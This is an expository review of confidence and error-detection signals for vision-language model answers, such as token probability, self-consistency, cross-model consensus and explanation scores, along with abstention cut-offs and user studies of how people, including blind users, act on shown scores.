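Scoring an explanation takes several calls to other models, but a VLM's own outputs give signs of whether it is right with less computation. As it writes, the VLM assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, and anyone who can read these probabilities can use them to measure its confidence without another call. An app can also ask the model how sure it is, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. An explanation score helps to catch wrong answers only if it finds some that these signs miss.

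### Three kinds of confidence

Token probability is the probability the model gave to the text of its answer. Researchers calculate it in several ways. If "bacon bits" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, they can use the first probability (0.9), the mean (0.8) or the product (0.63). The product tends to fall as answers get longer.

P(True) comes from a second question. The app shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

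P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out, such as "90%". It requires no access to probabilities.

He and colleagues compared their scores with P(True) and with the probability of the answer's first token, using LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

| Signal | Discriminability: A-OKVQA | Discriminability: MMMU-Pro | ECE: A-OKVQA | ECE: MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
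| Token probability | 0.252 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.356 |
| P(True) | 0.032 | −0.001 | 0.253 | 0.772 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.558 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.243 | 0.047 | 0.176 | 0.221 |
| Product of the two | 0.320 | 0.090 | 0.164 | 0.144 |

On A-OKVQA, token probability has by far the lowest ECE and separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Contrastiveness. The product has a wider gap between right and wrong answers, though multiplying scores can widen the gap without improving the ranking. On MMMU-Pro, the gap for token probability is no longer statistically significant, and the product does better on both measures. He and colleagues conclude that token probability is enough for simpler tasks but that complex reasoning needs explanation scores.

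One model released in 2023 is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the comparison leaves out VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people. On MMMU-Pro, the product's lead in discriminability is only 0.035, and nobody tested whether it could be due to chance. The product's ECE is also low partly because the model did so badly. P(True) hardly varied with correctness, so its ECE of 0.772 implies that LLaVA got at most about 23% of the questions right. Scoring every explanation 0 would therefore have given an ECE of 0.23 or less.

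The model also answered before reasoning on A-OKVQA but reasoned first on MMMU-Pro, and this difference alone could have made token probability less reliable on MMMU-Pro. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested newer VLMs on the same questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, token probability was often the best way to rank answers by how likely they were to be right, but reasoning made this ranking worse even where it improved accuracy.

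They attribute the decline to the reasoning revealing the answer before the model writes it. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the probability of the model's wrong answer, 3 inches, rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it. By the end, the token probability mostly measured whether the answer matched the reasoning. They found the same decline when the task was naming pet breeds, where reasoning helps little, so hard questions can't be the only cause. The MMMU-Pro result may therefore depend as much on when the probability was read as on how hard the questions were.

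He and colleagues did not test whether combining an explanation score with token probability works better than token probability alone. A developer who already has token probabilities would most need to know this, and a labelled sample would be enough to find out.

### Dark photographs and closed models

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked two small VLMs to name the food in 100 photographs, from four options each, and then degraded the photographs in six ways. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its token probability seemed much better at detecting errors, with an area under the ROC curve usually above 0.9, but token probability may fail on the photographs that blind people most need help with.

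But the model was right on 99 of the 100 clean photographs, so the 0.92 for that condition depends on where a single wrong answer ranked. The most severe low light produced 78 errors, far more than any other condition, and the area was only 0.62. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while average token probability fell by less than 0.06. The second model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the photograph before the model answers, because a confidence threshold would miss most of these errors.

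The token probabilities of newer and larger models also seem to contain information that the models don't state. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 33 models on kinds of task such as counting and reading charts. They measured how well token probabilities and stated confidence each tracked a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, after removing the difficulty shared by all models. On this measure, where 0 means no relationship, the open models' token probabilities on five questions of each kind averaged 0.26, while the confidence that the models stated just after answering averaged 0.13.

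These correlations are weak, and they concern kinds of task rather than single answers. Token probabilities are the better signal, but only two of the study's six proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, returned them. An app built on one of the other four would have to use stated confidence or a signal from outside the model.

### Stated confidence and the explanation beside it

If a model wrote "I am 90% confident" next to the noon explanation, a reader might take that confidence to apply to the clock and the shadows. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning it accompanies. The study used Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it with calibration training, which teaches a model to state confidence that matches how often it is right.

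The experiment replaced one part of a reasoning trace with a different version, kept the rest, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The table shows the share of replacements that barely changed the model's confidence.

| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning steps | 18–23% | 34–48% |
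| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

After training, the model's confidence was nearly the same whichever image description it was given, and it usually changed little even when the answer was different.

The team then hid more and more of the trace from the model before it stated its confidence. Its confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three quarters of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it.

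Finally, they compared the model's confidence just before and just after it wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it showed no general tendency to fall. In one trace, the original model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

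Yang and colleagues turn these tests into a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), which has two forms. Both use μ, the average of the confidence levels from 0 to 1, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each:

TGS-self = average of (μ with the model's own trace visible − μ with it hidden)

TGS-pair = average of (μ with a good trace − μ with a flawed one)

For TGS-pair, a flawed trace contains one planted error: a false detail in the description, a mistake in the reasoning, or a wrong answer. A score near 0 means the trace hardly affects confidence. A negative TGS-self means the model is more confident when it can't read its own reasoning.

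| Average over ten benchmarks | ECE | ROC area | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| After calibration training | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| After calibration training | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Training made the model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the improvement didn't come from closer attention to the reasoning. The model may have learned how often it is right on each kind of question, such as questions about charts, and may state that rate regardless of how well it read a particular chart.

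The small negative values of TGS-self are weak evidence, because hiding a whole trace is artificial and a model may behave oddly without it. Most of the benchmarks are also mathematical. On A-OKVQA, which is closer to everyday questions, TGS-self stayed positive after training for both model sizes. The low TGS-pair is stronger evidence, because planting one error in a trace leaves the model in a fairly normal situation. Such an error lowered confidence by less than 0.1 on average, and false visual details had the least effect.

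A false visual detail affects Visual Fidelity far more, often lowering it by 0.5 if the verifier notices. This is an advantage of scoring the explanation, because the score applies to the text the reader has just heard. Calibrated confidence applies to the answer and is not evidence for the reasons given.

### Whether the answer responds to the image

A system can also measure how much an answer depends on the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* describes a Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) for this. A program finds the region that the question is about and blurs it, and the model gives probabilities for its next token with the clear image and with the blurred one. The index is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

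VSI = KL(probabilities with the clear image ‖ probabilities with the blurred image)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. This method resembles the counterfactual edits described earlier but takes less computation. It blurs what the question asks about rather than what the explanation cites, so it can't test a particular reason.

Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of answers had an index below 0.05, meaning that the blur hardly changed the probabilities. Most of these answers could still be right, because the rest of the scene or the question's wording may be enough to answer from. The dangerous answers are wrong ones given with high confidence. For most models, they made up 25–30% of the least sensitive fifth of answers on HallusionBench, which uses many charts and visual illusions. The share was 10–25% on MMVP, a test of basic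 visual features, and 5–15% on POPE, which asks whether an object is present.

As a share of all answers, that is roughly 5–6% on HallusionBench and 1–3% on POPE. "High confidence" here means only that the token probability was above the model's own median on that benchmark. On 11 questions, three models were all wrong with high confidence and low sensitivity. In the six the paper shows, every token probability was above 0.99 and blurring the image had almost no effect, so no practical cut-off on token probability would have caught those errors.

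Low sensitivity is an unreliable warning of error on its own, and a model can also misread a detail to which it is highly sensitive. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of answers were wrong, compared with none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, the pattern reversed, with 15% of the least sensitive answers wrong and 25% of the most sensitive.

Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, token probability was the best signal in 10, a mixture that included visual sensitivity in 7, and visual sensitivity alone in 1. The mixtures had an advantage because the best of several was chosen using the same answers on which it was scored. Sensitivity did best on the science questions of another benchmark, with an ROC area of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but that figure comes from only 46 questions.

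### Asking the same model again

Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. A system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counts:

Consistency = (number of answers that match the most common answer) / (number of answers)

If a model answers "noon" seven times out of ten and "afternoon" three times, its consistency is 0.7. For open questions, the system also has to check whether "seasoning" and "spices" are the same answer, for example by using an entailment model.

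The method needs only the model's text, so it works with closed models. Welch and colleagues found that with ten answers per question, it stayed reliable, and often improved, when the models reasoned before answering. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much compute as generating one, but fewer may be enough. In tests on text questions, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining stated confidence with agreement between two answers worked better than using either signal alone with many more answers.

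Repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in such cases consistency is high even though the answer is wrong. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) give a clear example in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*. They showed eye charts of 61 letter Es to four chat apps and asked which way each E pointed. On four of the charts, every E pointed the same way, so a consistent reader should give one direction for the whole chart.

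In its fast mode, Gemini was consistent within a single reply in 96% of trials, but it identified only 43% of the letters correctly across all the E charts. It read the right-facing chart almost perfectly and scored 0% on the upward one, and most of its wrong answers were "right". The 96% figure doesn't measure consistency across repeated questions, so it doesn't contradict Welch and colleagues' result. Repeating the question probably wouldn't expose these errors either, because a model strongly biased toward answering "right" will presumably do so again.

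### Asking other models

Different models may at least make different errors. Claude mostly mistook the upward Es for downward ones, while Gemini tended to answer "right". Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer for each letter across all the models, modes and operators, and measured how often each model agreed with it in each of its two modes. These agreement rates had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. Gemini's fast mode, for example, agreed with the consensus on 44.2% of letters and was right on 43.0%.

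The correlation is based on eight points, and each model was compared with a consensus it had helped to form. The correlation also shows only that consensus can rank models without an answer key, not that it can check a single answer. In fast mode, all four models agreed on only 31.8% of the letters, and at least three agreed on 68.9%, so someone who asked all four apps about one letter would often have got no clear majority.

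Consensus works only when most of the agreeing models are right, and models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one large collection of test results and 60% on another. Both rates are at least about twice what would be expected by chance. Agreement was higher for more accurate models.

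Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, both are wrong on 5% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases.

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 85% |
| They agree and are wrong | 3% |
| They disagree and one is right | 10% |
| They disagree and both are wrong | 2% |

When the models agree, the answer is wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for one model alone. When they disagree, either model's answer is right only about 42% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a strong warning, and agreement is useful evidence that an answer is right. But agreement alone would not distinguish the 3% of answers that are wrong from the rest.

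*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that all the models agree on the same wrong answer, because no measure of agreement can detect those errors. Adding models lowers the floor only if some of the new ones avoid the mistake. If better models also make more similar mistakes, the remaining errors will be harder to catch by measuring agreement.

### Cost, access and blind spots

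| Signal | Extra work for each answer | Access needed | Wrong answers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | Confident misreadings, and errors that follow a reasoning trace |
| P(True) | One short call | Token probabilities | Errors that the model accepts when asked again |
| Stated confidence | A few words | Text | Errors on kinds of question that the model usually gets right |
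| Visual sensitivity | Finding and blurring a region, and one more run | Token probabilities and the image | Errors where the model used the image but misread it |
| Self-consistency | One to nine more answers | Text | Errors that the model repeats |
| Consensus | One answer from each added model | Several models and the image | Errors that the models share |
| Visual Fidelity | About three calls | A verifier and the image | Bad conclusions from true details, and misreadings that the verifier shares |
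| Contrastiveness | A call to mask the text, then one call and one entailment check per option | Text and a list of options | Invented details that favour the wrong answer |

The explanation scores aren't very expensive to compute. He et al. spent about $120 on model calls to score 4,500 explanations, or under three cents each. The delay may matter more to someone waiting for an answer. Blurring the image and rerunning the model took about a second for small models on a data-centre graphics chip, and the calls to a verifier can run at the same time once the questions exist.

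For an app that can't read token probabilities, asking a second model the original question is probably the best check to add first. It takes one call, needs no explanation, and can expose a misreading that the first model would repeat with full confidence. Visual Fidelity also relies on a second model to read the image, so if that model makes the same mistake as the first, both checks are likely to fail. The explanation score can help locate the problem. If two models answer "spices" and "bacon bits", the user learns only that they disagree, but if a question about the label fails, the user knows to photograph the label again.

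## Setting a cut-off and showing the score to a person

Someone who has an answer and a score has to decide whether to accept the answer, check it or do without it. An app can make part of this decision by withholding answers that score below a cut-off, or show the score and leave the decision to the user. In both cases, it helps to know how often answers with a given score are right.

### Turning a score into a probability

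A developer can take a sample of questions whose answers are known and calculate the share of right answers at each Visual Fidelity score. Most scores are 0, 0.5 or 1, so these shares are all the developer needs.

The product of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness takes many more values, so a curve suits it better. A common method, Platt scaling, fits this one:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

Here s is the score, and the developer chooses α and β to fit the labelled answers. A rising curve can lower the ECE, but it keeps the answers in the same order.

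The sample has to resemble real use, especially in the share of answers that are right. He and colleagues calculated the ECE for 500 of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers to A-OKVQA questions, 69.6% of them right, and for a subset of 100, half right. The average of the two scores had a lower ECE than their product on the full set (0.109 against 0.164) but a higher one on the subset (0.227 against 0.133). The model and the scoring method were the same both times, so a developer who tests on unusually hard questions could easily choose the wrong score.

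### Setting the cut-off by the cost of each error

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) gave models the option of not answering, an approach called selective prediction. A system answers only if its confidence reaches a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage but usually raises risk too.

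They also proposed a measure that puts a price on mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than nothing when

p > c / (1 + c)

Whitehead and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for a wrong answer. These correspond to accepting answers that are more than 50%, 91% and 99% likely to be right.

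People can often check an answer instead of giving up on it. Suppose that calling a sighted volunteer costs k points and always produces the right answer. Checking then earns 1 − k, so accepting the model's answer without a check is better only when

1 − p < k / (1 + c)

If the call carries a penalty of 0.2 and a mistake carries a penalty of 1, as it might for the colour of a pair of trousers, it makes sense to accept an answer with up to a 10% chance of being wrong. If the call's penalty stays the same but a mistake's is 100, as it might be for a medicine label, the limit is 0.2%. Abstaining makes sense only when the penalty of every available check outweighs its benefit.

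A single cut-off for a whole app can't suit both questions. Some of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed already adjust to the stakes. An app could do the same by asking how much a mistake would matter, or at least by using a stricter cut-off for questions about medicines.

### How many answers remain

Under strict cut-offs, models have left most questions unanswered. Whitehead and colleagues' best models got over 70% of questions right, but when the score was the model's own probability and only 1% of answers could be wrong, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of questions. Training a separate component to predict errors raised the share one model could answer from 6.8% to 15.6%. A year later, *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) reported 32.92%, double the previous best.

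In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tested newer models with a method similar to explanation scores. The VLM must supply image crops as evidence for its answer. A small second model then estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer fits the crops. The score is a weighted sum of these three estimates.

With this score, Gemini-3-Pro could answer 95% of the questions in V\* Bench, a test of fine detail in large images, with 5% of its answers wrong. The model already got 94.3% right when it answered every question, so the score improved its accuracy only slightly. On VizWiz, Gemini-3-Pro could answer only 8.1% of questions even with 20% of its answers wrong, and OpenAI's o3 could answer 11.7%.

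Some of that failure may come from how strictly the answers were marked. Rodriguez and Rohrbach counted 43.6% of Gemini-3-Pro's VizWiz answers as right, while He and colleagues counted 84% for the older GPT-4o on the questions they had selected. But an app whose cut-off was set using labels as strict as Rodriguez and Rohrbach's would hardly ever answer.

Moving a cut-off from one kind of question to another is also risky. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose a cut-off on one dataset, with a 2-point penalty for each mistake, and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on five others. On VizWiz, where o3 was right only 46.9% of the time, applying the cut-off gave about 6 points per 100 questions, while answering everything would have lost about 59. But it was far too strict for the easier questions in HR-Bench, where o3 was right 82% of the time. Applying it there gave about 18 points per 100 questions,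 while answering everything would have given 46.

### How many labelled cases it takes

Suppose a developer fixes a cut-off in advance and finds no mistakes among the answers that pass it. With 59 such answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For an error rate below 1%, it takes 299. The developer needs more answers if the sample contains any mistakes or if the cut-off was chosen from several.

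Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied nine confidence measures to five open-weight VLMs answering medical questions. They wanted at most 20% of the accepted answers to be wrong. A fixed cut-off of 0.8, without this kind of margin, exceeded that limit in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

Choosing the most lenient cut-off that had met the limit on a labelled sample was no better. On new questions, it broke the limit in 409 of 778 cases, because a cut-off that just passes on one sample has often passed by chance. When the team added a statistical margin to allow for this, the cut-off broke the limit in only 1 of 210 cases.

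The margin reduces the share of answers the team can accept. With 500 labelled questions and a 20% error limit, they could accept 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on one dataset. At a 5% limit, they could accept no answers from any model. The models were right only 31% to 72% of the time, so the team should be able to accept more answers from better models. However, even a 20% error rate is too high for a medicine label.

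Expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the ROC curve didn't predict how many answers the team could accept. On the same dataset, 7.6% of the answers from all five models passed the cut-off when scored with the measure that had the lowest ECE (3.1%), compared with 11.5% for simple token-based measures. Both test results average over all the answers, but a strict cut-off depends on the ones with the highest scores.

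The guarantee also covers only questions like those in the sample. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the scanner or question style changes. Several questions about one image provide less evidence than the same number of questions about different images, and some of the guarantees no longer held when the team accounted for this. For an app, a hundred photographs from one user's kitchen would be less useful than photographs from a hundred different kitchens.

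### Looking again before giving up

An app can also try to improve a doubtful answer before deciding whether to withhold it. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) aims to reduce unnecessary abstention by gathering more evidence from the image. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gathers that evidence from zoomed crops. Claims with clearly high or low scores are decided immediately, and the model looks at the image again only for borderline ones.

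The test claims were about whether an object was in a photograph, and half of them were false. To keep errors among the accepted claims to 5%, a system that could only accept or abstain had to abstain on 82% of the claims. At a guaranteed error rate of 10%, letting the system look again raised the share of claims it could accept from 23% to 32%. For claims about left and right, mirroring the image, which should make a true claim false, is more useful than zooming. Mirroring raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.57 to 0.77.

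Xu and colleagues keep the highest score from several looks, so a second look can raise the score of a true or false claim but never lower it. With the cut-off set before the second look, the error rate exceeded its limit in almost every trial. The developer therefore has to set the cut-off using scores from after the second look. A user who keeps retaking a photograph until the score passes would presumably have the same problem.

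### How people used the scores

If an app shows the score instead of applying a cut-off, how useful the score is depends on what people do with it. He and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from A-OKVQA and 100 from VizWiz. LLaVA-v1.5-7B had answered half of each set correctly. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image, and judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure.

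Each participant judged ten answers, five of them right, without knowing the proportion. Each version of the study had thirty participants and produced 300 judgements, three for each answer. Participants had to wait for a timer, based on the length of the explanation, before they could reply. They gained 10 cents for a correct judgement and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, but their bonus could not fall below zero.

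The table gives the results for A-OKVQA. Only the accuracy column excludes "unsure" replies. The share of right answers accepted can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 78.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| Random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 69.3% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
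| Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 82.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 84.7% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 81.3% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Average of the two | 66.2% | 52.7% | 86.0% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 81.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |

Showing participants the product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut false acceptance by 15.4 points. Showing a random number instead cut false acceptance by 10 points, about two thirds as much, but left accuracy almost unchanged. Participants who saw random numbers became more suspicious of every answer, right or wrong.

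Comparing how often people accepted right and wrong answers shows whether a score helped them tell the two apart or only made them more cautious. Without a score, participants accepted right answers 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was 19 points with a random number and 36 with the product, so the product helped. The drop in false acceptance alone is weak evidence of this, because a warning that the AI makes mistakes might have caused much of the same drop.

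*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which hedged wording made people accept fewer of an AI's answers without making their decisions more accurate. In another earlier study, confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. But when readers can't see the image, a score based on it gives them information they could not have worked out themselves.

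The evidence that the product score helps is stronger than the evidence for how the scores rank. The published margins of error, about 3 points for each accuracy figure, are probably too narrow because they treat all the judgements as independent, although each person made ten. The product score's lead over no score is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but its 4-point lead over the average could easily be chance.

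The choice of questions may also have favoured the scores. He and colleagues drew 50 random sets of 100 questions and kept the set with the lowest ECE, which they describe as a way to keep the sample representative. If they simply took the lowest value, they picked questions on which the scores worked unusually well.

On VizWiz, the study tested only Visual Fidelity. Showing people the score raised their accuracy from 59.4% to 64.7% and cut false acceptance from 55.3% to 44.7%, while false rejection hardly changed (20.0% and 19.3%). The improvement seems to reflect more than added caution, but the study did not test random scores on VizWiz for direct comparison.

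He and colleagues also don't report how well a simple cut-off would have done on the same 100 answers. If accepting every answer above some value of the product would have been right 70% of the time, the participants' judgment added nothing to the score. It might add more in daily life, where people have information about their own kitchen that no model has.

### Labels, numbers and descriptions

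The name of the score seemed to matter little. Accuracy was 70.2% when He and colleagues presented the product as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct, 67.5% when they presented the same numbers as a measure of accurate image details, and 68.5% when they presented them as a measure of ruling out other choices. The team concludes that people respond to the score's value rather than to its label.

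That holds less well for Contrastiveness, where accuracy was 64.1% when the score was given its own description and 69.1% when it was described as general confidence. The difference could be due to chance. If the descriptions don't matter, though, people are probably reading every score as the probability that the answer is right. Reading Visual Fidelity that way is a mistake, because it doesn't assess the model's conclusion.

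Replacing numbers with words did matter. For Visual Fidelity, the team listed up to two details the verifier had confirmed and up to two it had not. For Contrastiveness, they listed the other options the explanation also supported (those with an entailment probability of at least 0.5).

| A-OKVQA | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity, number | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
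| Visual Fidelity, description | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Contrastiveness, number | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Contrastiveness, description | 61.3% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
| Both, numbers | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Both, descriptions | 67.2% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

Listing unverified details helped, and on VizWiz it raised accuracy to 69.1%, compared with 64.7% when people were shown the number. One likely reason is that people can judge which details matter. The noon explanation's score of 0.50 gives the clock and the shadows equal weight, but a reader who learns that the verifier couldn't confirm the sun's position knows that the main argument has failed.

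Listing the surviving alternatives led people to reject nearly twice as many right answers, while they accepted just as many wrong ones. A reader who is told that the explanation also fits "afternoon" has a reason to doubt "noon" but no way to choose between them. The list also doesn't show how much better the explanation fits the given answer, and some of the alternatives may be near-synonyms, such as "barren" for "empty".

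### Becoming sure without becoming right

In a second study, participants judged each answer first on its own, again after reading the explanation, and a third time after also seeing the scores. These are the shares of all judgements for the group that saw both scores as numbers, calculated from the published rates.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | 13% | 34% | 58% |
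| Wrong judgement | 9% | 28% | 32% |
| Unsure | 77% | 38% | 10% |

The explanation led many people to make up their minds, but nearly as many of the new judgements were wrong as right. Most of the judgements added after the scores appeared were correct. The benefit was smaller in the group that saw only the Visual Fidelity score, where showing it added about 9 percentage points of correct judgements and 5 of wrong ones.

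He et al. paid bonuses only for the final judgement, so participants had little reason to commit earlier. That probably explains some of the fall in "unsure" replies. No group saw a random number at the last step, so some of the improvement may also come from having another chance to think.

### Does a lower calibration error help people?

He and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) explains about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy, and conclude that calibration is important to a score's usefulness. To test this, they showed people four scores with the same label.

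| Score shown | ECE on the 100 questions | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity | 0.270 | 61.3% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 69.1% |
| Average | 0.227 | 66.2% |
| Product | 0.133 | 70.2% |

These four pairs do give a figure of about 60%, but with only four points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong nearly a quarter of the time.

The conclusion also can't hold for every score. The older commonsense plausibility score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, yet its ECE on the same questions was 0.075, lower than that of any score in the table. Nobody showed this score to participants, but it seems very unlikely that it would have helped them more than the product did.

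People can also learn to correct for a badly calibrated score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour among moving dots, using only the AI's stated confidence. They improved even when the AI was overconfident, underconfident, or more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high. Participants in He and colleagues' study judged only ten answers each, which leaves little time to learn. Blind users have more time, but they often never find out which answers were wrong, so it is safer to recalibrate the score before showing it.

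### When most answers are right

Half of the answers in the user study were wrong, far more than people would see from a good model. GPT-4o, for example, got 91% of the A-OKVQA questions right. Suppose people saw 1,000 of its answers, 910 right and 90 wrong, and reacted to them at the same rates as in the study.

| Out of 1,000 answers | No score | Random number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55 | 46 | 41 |
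| Right answers rejected | 127 | 164 | 79 |

The product would prevent 14 false acceptances and 48 false rejections, so most of the benefit would come from people trusting correct answers. A random number would prevent 9 false acceptances but add 37 false rejections.

Even with the product, people would reject about 121 answers, and about two thirds of those would be right, so a rejection should lead to a check.

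Whether a score is worth using depends on how serious a mistake would be. Compared with accepting every answer, people who saw the product would avoid 49 mistakes but would reject or be unsure about 170 right answers. That is about 3.5 needless checks for each mistake avoided, compared with about 5.5 if they saw no score. The extra checking is worthwhile when the question is about a medicine label, but not when it is about the colour of a pair of trousers.

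The rates would probably not carry over exactly. People who find that an AI is usually right tend to accept more of its answers, so they would reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones. GPT-4o's explanations may also be more persuasive than LLaVA's, and the product separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers slightly less well (discriminability of 0.266, against 0.320 for LLaVA).

### What blind and low-vision people did with conflicting descriptions

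He and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States with a university degree. They did not specifically recruit blind or low-vision users, and they name testing with those communities as future work. Hiding an image from sighted people imitates the lack of visual information, but not the experience of listening through a screen reader or having used such apps for years.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, did study blind and low-vision people, but tested a different kind of help. Three models described each image three times. Fifteen participants then looked for unreliable claims about nine images in one of three formats: a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a combined description with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

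Participants reported an average of 0.53 unreliable claims per image with the single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary, 4.9 times as many as with the single description. They rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7 with the single description and 3.93 with the summary.

These totals include only claims that the researchers could check against the image, leaving out opinions and irrelevant comments, so the increase did not come from suspicion alone.

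| | Single description | List of nine | Combined, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly reported as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrongly reported | 5 | 17 | 13 |

False alarms rose more slowly than correct reports, so the share of reports that were correct rose from 78% to 88%. However, nine descriptions contain more claims than one and probably more errors, so participants had more to find and didn't necessarily become 4.9 times as good at spotting the errors in a given description. The researchers also chose images that were likely to make models disagree.

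Participants almost always relied on inconsistency to decide what to report when they had several descriptions, but mostly on missing detail or tentative wording when they had only one. Those latter cues can mislead. One participant trusted a bar chart description because it sounded factual and didn't hedge, although it was among those with the most errors. Inconsistency can also mislead, and another participant doubted a correct figure on a map because only some of the models mentioned it.

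Eleven of the 15 people who had to listen to the descriptions liked the summary best, and most found a list of nine descriptions too much to remember. They disagreed about how to show support for a claim. Five preferred to hear which models had made it, four wanted a percentage, four wanted no indicator and two preferred words such as "well supported". An app should probably let people choose among these options.

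These results fit He and colleagues' finding that naming the doubtful details helps, though the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted reports of unreliable claims and did not measure whether people accepted an answer. Neither study shows how often a blind person would act on a wrong answer after hearing a score.

With both, people may also trust the help itself too much. He and colleagues list over-reliance on the scores as a risk, and in their study even random scores led participants to accept fewer right answers. In Chen and colleagues' study, one participant said that she felt secure about whatever all the models agreed on, but a mistake made by all the models would also have appeared in that part of the summary.
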